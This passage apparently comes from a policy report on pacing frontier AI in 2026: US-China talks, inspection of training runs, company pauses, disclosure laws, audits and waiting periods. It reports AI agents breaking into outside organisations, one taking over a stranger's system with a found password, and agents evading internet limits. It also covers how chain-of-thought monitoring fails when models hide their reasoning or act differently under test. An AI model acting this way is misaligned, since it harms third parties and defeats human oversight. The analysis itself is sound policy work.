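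A release delay also doesn't slow the most advanced work, so it would do nothing to prevent another accident like the one at Hugging Face. A limit on compute does slow that work, but it also reduces the lead. A government could combine the two, using later releases to regain some of the lead lost to the compute limit.

### Whether copying matters that much

These calculations depend on the 6.5-month figure, which some researchers think is far too high. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that outputs from the best American models give a new model a helpful start in reasoning, but that Chinese laboratories make most of their progress themselves. If so, cutting off their access would barely slow them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs* takes a middle position. It says the benefits are very uneven, and large for a company that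 lacks a particular skill, but that most distillation is the fairly dull work of cleaning up existing data.

Copying may help most where it is most dangerous. ChinaTalk suggests that Chinese companies have copied most in programming by AI agents, where they are also closest to the Americans. The same skill helps AI build its successor and break into other people's computers. It is hard to protect because customers must receive the programs they pay for, and a rival who buys one can run it to check that it works, then train on it.

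American companies have started to resist distillation by hiding most of their models' reasoning and looking for suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests it has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects them to find ways round its defences. If the defences work and IFP is right, Chinese models should fall noticeably further behind during 2027. If they don't fall behind, Beren is probably right, and the United States would lose more of its lead by slowing down alone than ChinaTalk expects.

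The result would also matter for Anthropic's case for tighter chip controls and action against distillation. The company wants democracies to have a commanding lead by 2028 to avoid a "neck-and-neck" race. In the race model, safety depends on the lead divided by enmity. A longer lead makes the leader more careful, but if the controls raise both the lead and enmity by half, nobody becomes safer. Chinese officials have complained about the export controls for years, so some increase in enmity seems likely.

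### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI risk in Switzerland in 2024, and the talks went badly. Chinese officials treated American fears of runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal for limits as "a trap". The two governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026.

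When Amodei and other American executives called for a slower pace that September, China's Foreign Ministry accused them of "fearmongering". According to The Brussels Times, Beijing was suspicious because a slowdown that bound both countries would preserve the American lead just as China was narrowing the gap and adding electricity generation much faster than the United States. The essay in which Amodei called for a slowdown also proposed tighter export controls, which made the offer look even less neutral.

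Some Chinese officials do seem worried. That same month, China's spy chief warned in an article that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that the warning reflected private thinking in Xi Jinping's government (*AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*, 2026). If the party fears losing power to AI, it has a reason to limit the technology even if it doesn't trust the United States.

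Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. They set up a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese write "AI". The American term reflects Trump's dislike of the usual name and doesn't mean that the talks cover only machines beyond human ability. Neither side agreed to slow down. Before the summit, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) had argued in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two governments weren't ready to do so but still had plenty to discuss.

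Even a channel for the US and China to warn each other about AI incidents would take some work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then need to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on, and probably employ technical staff to run the channel. Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might count. Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack, which would be valuable even if both kept racing.

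In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the US and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said afterwards the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

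The rivalry continued around these meetings. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two leaders planned to meet again in Miami in December, before their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January.

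### What inspectors would need to see

Senior American officials doubt that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement with China on AI. For the largest training runs, they are probably too pessimistic about verification. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, and training a frontier model takes 10²⁷. Finishing in 100 days would require about 290,000 chips and roughly 400 megawatts, about as much electricity as 300,000 American homes use. Newer chips would need less power, but a government would still struggle to hide such a site from satellites, and very few companies make the chips.

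Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. They could require a developer to save copies of its model at regular intervals during training. To check that these records were accurate, the inspectors could repeat some stretches of the training themselves. If a developer had falsified 5% of the stretches, inspectors who repeated 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one falsified stretch. This works only at sites the government has declared, so inspectors would also need records of where chips went after leaving the factory. Those records would have to cover Chinese chipmakers as well as Nvidia.

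Both countries would worry about spying. Anthropic did not let METR publish its best evidence about the company's research, so it would be even less willing to let Chinese inspectors read its training records. Inspectors might begin with less sensitive information, such as the number of chips at a site and the power it uses, or the two governments might let a neutral body see the more sensitive records.

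Inspection also gets harder as algorithms improve. If efficiency keeps tripling each year, then after four years developers could train a model as good as today's best with about 3,600 of those chips and five megawatts. A government could hide an operation that small in a factory. A treaty that relied on counting large data centres would need lower limits and more inspectors every year, or would have to last only as long as it took to make AI safe.

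Detection deters cheating only if it leads to a penalty. In the race model's example, a follower that honours the agreement gets 0.5 and one that cheats successfully expects about 0.8. If the leader only retakes first place when it catches the cheat, the follower ends up with 0.5 and has lost nothing by trying. If the follower also suffers a penalty worth 0.3, it ends up with 0.2, and it does better by complying once the chance of detection exceeds one half. The penalty could be a loss of trade or chips, or the leader could resume its own development. The response would have to come quickly, because a cheat that gained even four months might have systems that could do twice as much.

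### Slowing alone and slowing together

Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, told The Contrarian's *What Do Dictators and Rogue AI Have in Common* that she worries most about people using AI to make weapons and about agents escaping human control. She doesn't think the companies' promises to pace themselves are enough. Both dangers are also reasons to include China in any agreement, since terrorists could use a Chinese model and an escaped Chinese agent could attack American hospitals.

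Whether China would accept a limit on AI depends on the kind of limit. A freeze would keep China behind, just as it would smaller AI companies. Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China won't agree to stay permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal. A shared ceiling at the level of today's best American AI might appeal to Beijing more, because Chinese companies could catch up to it within a year or so, but Trump would probably hate it for the same reason.

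Threats work best while the United States still has something to withhold. It has already restricted the best chips, and Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few of the less advanced chips they are still allowed to buy because they want to develop their own, though he thinks they are many years behind. As they catch up, promises to sell them chips and threats to cut them off become less persuasive.

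The halt to superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares want is a much larger undertaking than a pacing agreement. They would leave at most about eight H100s unmonitored. Training a frontier model on that many chips would take about 10,000 years, so the limit makes sense only for people who expect much more efficient methods or fear that violators will combine many small sites. The limit would cover universities and small firms as well as big companies. A pacing agreement could start with a few dozen large data centres and exempt everyone else, which would make it easier to verify but less protective if training came to need much less computing power.

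ChinaTalk's analysis concludes that the United States could regulate AI on its own, because slowing down would threaten its lead less than many people believe. This seems right for a delay of a few months, which would also show Beijing that Washington was willing to accept some of the disadvantages of slowing down. But the delay would use up an advantage that Washington might otherwise have traded for Chinese restraint.

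Amodei wrote in September that slowing down by "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. If Chinese companies kept up their present pace, they would draw level about seven months into a complete American halt. They might slow down as they ran out of models to copy, but this is untested because nobody has seen Chinese companies try to lead. To get the full two years, an American government would need inspectors in Chinese data centres well before the end of the first year.

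## Restraint that AI companies impose on themselves

A company can slow its own work without a treaty or data-centre inspections. Anthropic published the first policy for doing so in 2023, and other leading AI companies followed. In these policies, companies make if-then commitments of the kind Karnofsky recommends. If a model gains a certain dangerous ability, the company is committed to going no further until it has the right safeguards.

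### How the promises work

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a fairly typical example of self-imposed restraint. OpenAI tests its models in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model counts as High if it could make an existing route to severe harm easier, and as Critical if it could open a new one. A High model needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A Critical model needs them during development as well, because it could do harm before release.

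Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* reports that on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the top level, Critical, in cybersecurity, and paused internal work on it that didn't meet stricter controls. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September but limited access to its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

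Anthropic's policy had an earlier and easier test in February 2025, when the company's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. For such a model, the policy required stronger protection for the weights and a block on dangerous answers. If Anthropic couldn't provide these at once, it had to weaken the model or postpone its release. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Amodei delayed the release for almost a week to run tests while he was closing an investment round worth billions. The tests showed that the model was less capable than the staff had feared, and Anthropic released it.

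The policy did change what people at Anthropic did, and it caused a week's delay. The delay would have been far longer if the model had failed the tests and the safeguards had taken six months to build. Anthropic also wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results itself.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had pledged to pause whenever a model crossed a threshold and the safeguards were missing, whatever its competitors were doing. It withdrew that pledge in the version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

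Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pledge was that if only careful developers stop, careless ones will set the pace of development and everyone may end up less safe. It also said that it often couldn't tell from tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. In place of the pledge, it now publishes safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models.

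The argument about careless rivals is reasonable, but it greatly weakens the pledge. Amodei himself says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic decides what counts as a significant lead, and unless it counts a few months, the condition for pausing will hardly ever hold.

OpenAI has a similar exception. TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI's 2025 framework doesn't rule out releasing a critical-risk model if a competitor has already released a similar one. If companies keep exceptions like these, one reckless release could free all the others from their promises.

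### The incidents and pauses of 2026

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, other companies found that their own models had done similar things. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations, and that Meta disclosed a break-in by its Muse model in August. Anthropic's share prospectus later described four models that had reached outside systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. A testing partner had left the internet connection on by mistake, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). One of the models, given an impossible task, kept trying, found a stored password and used it to take control of a stranger's system.

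Employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in favour of slower development, and Amodei later borrowed its title. On 18 August OpenAI said it had put a two-week pause on the reward-based training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training exercises, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

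Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He asked AI companies to admit *embedded evaluators*, independent assessors with nearly the same access as an employee. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, which it could do without anyone else's consent, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

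Amodei also explained that he hadn't wanted a slowdown in 2023 because the models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so they could use the extra time to study them. But TechRadar pointed out that month that no company had named a model it would delay because of his plan.

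OpenAI soon had to stop again, after an agent got round the limits on its internet access during a training task on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and by 28 September it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. Giving up a finished product is much more expensive than signing a statement. But both of OpenAI's broad training pauses followed a containment failure, whereas a safety framework is supposed to make a company pause before one happens.

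### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November Amodei gave dates for pacing. Anthropic is delaying the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. According to Mynavi News, the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than a hundred others. It now trains and runs its most sensitive models only on computers that few employees can access. It is also revising its training data and exercises to improve alignment. Small-scale research continues, and Anthropic says it will wait longer if the safeguards aren't good enough in January.

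WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident led to the delay. Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" in an industry where the leaders are close together. That seems fair, since six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead.

Customers won't notice for a while, because a model reaches them long after pretraining begins. The blog Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models on 9 November. Its author thinks the company lost more earlier, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by doing so.

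Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the new delay was announced. This is weak evidence that investors weren't worried by it, because the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, and funds that track those indexes had to buy them.

The other new measure is the 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to build its successors. Anthropic's staff can keep using the previous model for that work, so during the wait the company loses only the new model's improvement over the old one. Anthropic's September and November releases were 48 days apart. At that rate, researchers would go without the newest model's help for a little under a third of the time.

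The wait also depends on distinguishing safety research from research that makes models more capable, which is often hard. A tool that finds mistakes in a model's reasoning can make the model safer and also help it solve harder problems. Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety research. Amodei suggested that an evaluator could judge such cases, but as Tech Trenches notes, he didn't say that anyone would check the 14 days or publish a record of how staff had used the model. He calls the wait an experiment, but outsiders will learn very little from it without such a record.

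### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

*People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on the same day, adds a series of capability thresholds to Altman's limit on superintelligence. A developer could cross each one only after showing it had sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on *monitorability*, how well people can tell what a model is doing and why.

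Developers now rely heavily on reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If an agent writes that it will search for a password, a person or another AI system can stop it. This monitoring fails if the written reasoning leaves out what drives the model's behaviour, or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

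OpenAI had suggested a limit before, in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), where Altman and his colleagues wrote that the world could agree to cap how much frontier models improve each year. The 2026 proposal is more specific about what to measure, but it contains no figure, date or enforcement body. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI also left the role of governments open.

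### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI prefers to use perplexity as its measure. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three pieces of text that actually come next. The geometric mean of these probabilities is the cube root of their product, 1/64, which is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. A better model that assigns the same pieces probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 has a perplexity of about 2.5.

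OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which would be 1.39 for the first of these models and 0.92 for the second. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, puts GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at 0.91 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November. A model at about 0.76 began to produce important new results in mathematics. Small differences compound over a long text. Taken at face value, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the newer model assigns a real passage of 100 pieces about three million times the probability that GPT-4 did.

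Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they have reached a definite milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to reading the chain of thought. He hasn't proposed a first limit. He also hasn't said exactly what would count as reaching the milestone or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

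Laboratories' figures are hard to compare, partly because their software cuts text into pieces differently. If two companies' models give a whole passage the same probability, but one company cuts it into 100 pieces and the other into 125, the second model will score 0.80 when the first scores 1.00. The lower score makes the second model look better by more than twice the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although both predict the passage equally well. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests dividing by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of pieces, which would give both models the same score.

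Companies would also have to use the same test text, because computer code is much more predictable than a novel. OpenAI tests on its own private code. It let Microsoft test a model on that code, and the model's score of 0.819 is comparable with OpenAI's because both companies split text into pieces the same way. Most rivals don't have access to the code, and one that did could cheat by training on it. A neutral body could avoid both problems by keeping a test text secret and running every company's models on it.

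A harder problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. During that time, its models learned to reason through long problems, mostly from training done after pretraining. A perplexity limit set at GPT-4's level would therefore have missed nearly all the progress of those years. Pachocki acknowledges this limitation, and it is one reason OpenAI also wants other tests.

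Perplexity still has an advantage over compute as a basis for limits, because it falls when developers find better algorithms, a change that a count of calculations would miss. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure for many kinds of pacing agreement and asked other companies to publish their figures. Zvi thinks Anthropic may be unable to publish its own before 14 December, the end of the restrictions on what it can say after its stock-market listing.

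### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside OpenAI can verify its perplexity figures, and Anthropic's delay has much the same problem. Tech Trenches objects that only Anthropic knows when it originally meant to start pretraining. Outsiders won't see the new start date either, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough.

The prospectus provides some support for the company's account. On 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so Anthropic very probably did postpone something. But it told investors that the delay was to protect its weights and other intellectual property from theft, which a company might do for purely commercial reasons. Amodei added alignment as a reason for the delay in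 November.

Zvi reports that Anthropic also told investors its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he concludes from the same filing that the company's main business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Outsiders have to weigh the 14-day wait against that plan.

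Embedded evaluators could settle some of these questions by inspecting the schedules and training records directly. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in certain narrow categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

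These terms are better than what came before. That same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish. Other evaluators still have much less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

METR's access has been less useful to the public than to METR, because Anthropic removed so much from its November report on the pace of research. Zvi thinks the companies haven't fully delivered the employee-like access they promised, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. The companies also choose their own evaluators, so one that disliked a critical report could look for a gentler reviewer next time.

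The six METR employees can also read only a limited amount. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects to the comparison with bank supervisors because large banks get whole teams of them. If each METR employee spent five minutes per test run, the six would need about a year of full working days to read the 141,000 runs that Anthropic reviewed in July. They could check a sample or have an AI system read the runs, but they would then have to trust that system.

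A team of six would be better suited to a narrower job. Anthropic could give METR its training schedule in advance, and METR could later confirm whether the company had kept to it, without publishing the dates. The same team could check which projects used a new model during its first 14 days. These checks would answer the objection that nobody can see the delay, though the public still would not know whether the safeguards were any good.

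Outsiders need an arrangement like this because companies don't always report problems promptly. Google didn't disclose Gemini's three break-ins until September, four months after they happened and after The Wall Street Journal had asked about them.

### Rivals, antitrust law and the White House Accord

Even a delay that METR had confirmed would bind only Anthropic. As in the race model, a company that takes precautions alone may only change which company leads. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and Zuckerberg has rejected a coordinated slowdown. Agreeing on a common pace would be the obvious remedy, but American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products.

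The four consumers who sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September claim the companies made such an agreement. According to NPR, they say it will slow improvements to the AI subscriptions they pay for. To win, they must show that the companies actually agreed. A company may lawfully slow down by itself, even if it hopes others will follow, and several executives publicly praising the same essay is fairly weak evidence of a deal.

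If the companies did make a deal, it might violate antitrust law even if its purpose was safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that cheap work would endanger the public, but the court refused to accept safety as an excuse for suppressing competition. AI companies might succeed in distinguishing a shared safety standard from a ban on price competition, but a careful lawyer would still tell them not to agree on a release date. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

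The government's support so far consists mainly of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to set up internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord covers Meta and Nvidia as well as the companies whose leaders had endorsed a slower pace, so it gives evaluators some access to companies that might not have invited them.

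The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". If a company dismissed its auditor, no court could use the accord to make it hire another. The accord also can't exempt the companies from antitrust law, which would normally take an act of Congress.

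## Laws that set conditions on development

The White House Accord has no penalties, but a legislature can punish a company that breaks its promises. Lawmakers can also regulate more of a developer's work than the accord does. They can make companies publish safety plans and report accidents, send in outside auditors, require approval before a release, set conditions on training, or limit how quickly one model may help build the next. As of December 2026, the American and European laws on frontier models mostly require disclosure.

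### Disclosure and incident reports

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The statute, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning. If a developer of such a model has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish a framework for managing *catastrophic risk*. The term means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a model that evades control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without real human oversight.

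With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk tests, including any part outsiders played in them. It must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks of using its models internally.

SB 53 makes a company follow its own framework, so the state can penalise it for breaking promises that used to be voluntary. But the company decides what to promise, and it may weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a framework for SB 53 separate from its usual safety policy. A company could put modest promises in the legal document and bolder ones in a blog post, where breaking them would bring no fine under the framework rule.

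SB 53's duty to report accidents generally doesn't cover an incident that injures nobody and does limited damage, unless the model deceived its developer to get round its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Google may therefore have had no duty to report Gemini's break-ins at three companies.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives companies less time to report. Illinois has passed SB 315, which Amodei also classes as transparency legislation.

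The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|
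| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Revenue threshold | $500 million for the main duties | $500 million | None |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
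| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |

The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, according to BillTrack50, which is about ten minutes' revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual sales. The European maximum for the same company would be $1.5 billion, which might change a decision about a release. It is too early to judge how strictly officials will apply the European and New York laws, because the Commission has been able to impose such fines for only four months and New York's law isn't yet in force.

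The EU has already postponed another part of its Act. An amending law that took effect in July moved the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also moved the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Officials had not finished the technical standards that companies would need to follow. The postponement leaves hospitals and employers without rules that lawmakers agreed on in 2024, but it doesn't relax the duties on frontier developers.

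### Outside audits

Disclosure laws rely mostly on what companies report about themselves. In September 2026 California passed SB 813 to encourage independent checks. The text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for approving auditors as "independent verification organizations". An approved auditor may charge the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

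SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor. A developer with something to hide can decline, so the companies that benefit most from the law are likely to be those that would have welcomed an audit anyway.

The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026, is stricter. It would make large developers hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Companies that failed to comply could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, which would give a company much more reason to fix it than California's $1 million fine.

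Even so, an auditor may only check that a company followed its plan. If the plan requires one hour of biological testing, an hour of poor tests would pass. Mowshowitz supports audits but asks who will decide what a risk report must contain and whether it is good enough. He doubts that anyone could write requirements that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game, or for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google if they chose to. He adds that the big laboratories already test their models before release, and that a legal duty to test wouldn't by itself give the results any force. He wants Anthropic to explain how it would give them force.

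Companies might also shop around for a favourable audit. Suppose each of five auditors has an independent 20% chance of missing a dangerous fault. A developer that could consult all five and publish only the most favourable report would have a 67% chance of getting a clean one. If the government assigned one auditor at random, that chance would be 20%. In June, Anthropic proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, according to The Decoder. The proposal would also require risk reports every six months and incident reports within 15 days.

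### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published an outline for a federal law that goes well beyond disclosure. Mynavi News says it would apply to companies whose AI is at or near the frontier. Its five principles are:

1. Companies would assess a model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would publish serious incidents.
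2. A government agency or licensed outsiders would test and audit models. The authorities could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. The authorities could block training or use of a model that reached certain levels of ability without matching safety and security.

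The outline has no bill text yet and omits some of the hardest details. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei suggests no values for the thresholds in the fifth principle.

### Approval before release

The second principle would give officials the authority to keep a model off the market, which SB 53 doesn't. They need this authority to act on the problems that audits find. The European Commission has part of it. It can demand information, evaluate a general-purpose model itself, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before release, and the Act generally doesn't cover research and testing before a model reaches the market.

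In the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed American officials, the White House discussed requiring government clearance before some frontier models could be released, according to the National Law Review. It reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the requirement to a drug review. The cybersecurity order that Trump signed in early June was much weaker.

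That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes the episode and adds that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release too, and that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. So the government could already restrict a model without an approval law. A statute could require the government to state its reasons, apply the same test to every company and answer to a court.

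Officials would still have to make difficult judgements. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argues that disputes over what to block are unavoidable because the science of assessing AI risk is so immature. Lifland would still rather have governments decide than leave each company to weigh the public's safety against its own interests.

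A developer could get around an approval rule by submitting a cautious version of a model and changing it afterwards. Extra training or new tools can make an approved model much more capable, so the law would have to define when a change requires a new review. Too loose a definition would let companies avoid reviews, while too strict a one might make a company wait for approval before repairing a security flaw.

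### Conditions on training

Amodei would let authorities block training as well as release, but they can't test a model before it is trained. They would have to predict its abilities from smaller models or pause training at intervals to test it. For example, a developer could pause each time the training compute doubled. A run that had reached 10²⁶ calculations would pause three more times before it reached 10²⁷.

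The regulator would also need to decide what counts as reaching a threshold. A model might fail a hacking test on its own but pass with better instructions or a few more tools. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold could leave those out of the test, and its report would be accurate but not very informative. Independent testers could try harder to bring out the ability, but they would need enough time and computing power.

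Lifland would rather limit the compute that companies use for AI research and development. Officials can count chips more easily than judge whether a safeguard is adequate, and a limit doesn't require them to know which ability will be dangerous. But a company could describe a research run as customer service or safety work, and researchers with better algorithms could achieve more under the same limit. The limit would also slow harmless research, which a threshold would in principle leave alone.

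Lifland's disagreement with Amodei goes further. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, which the United States can't achieve without China. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the two governments try to reach a deal.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to address the danger that models will improve their successors faster than people can understand the changes. The law would require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days after a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" is finished, and an agency could extend it substantially. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is a shorter version of this rule.

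The effect of a required wait depends on how long each generation takes to build. Suppose a developer needs each new model to build the next one, but must wait *w* days before starting a build that takes *b* days. The developer can then complete about 365/(*w* + *b*) generations a year.

| Days to build a generation | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.2 a year | 1.0 | 0.9 |
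| 90 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 12 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 37 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 365 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

With a 90-day wait, the company can't complete more than about four generations a year, even if its AI builds each one almost instantly. It could build more models by running several projects at once, but a series in which each model helps build the next would still advance by only about four models a year. The rule has little effect while progress is slow. A company that needs 300 days to build a model loses less than a quarter of its pace, while one that needs a single day loses almost 99%. This suits a rule against runaway self-improvement, because the danger is greatest when AI builds new models quickly.

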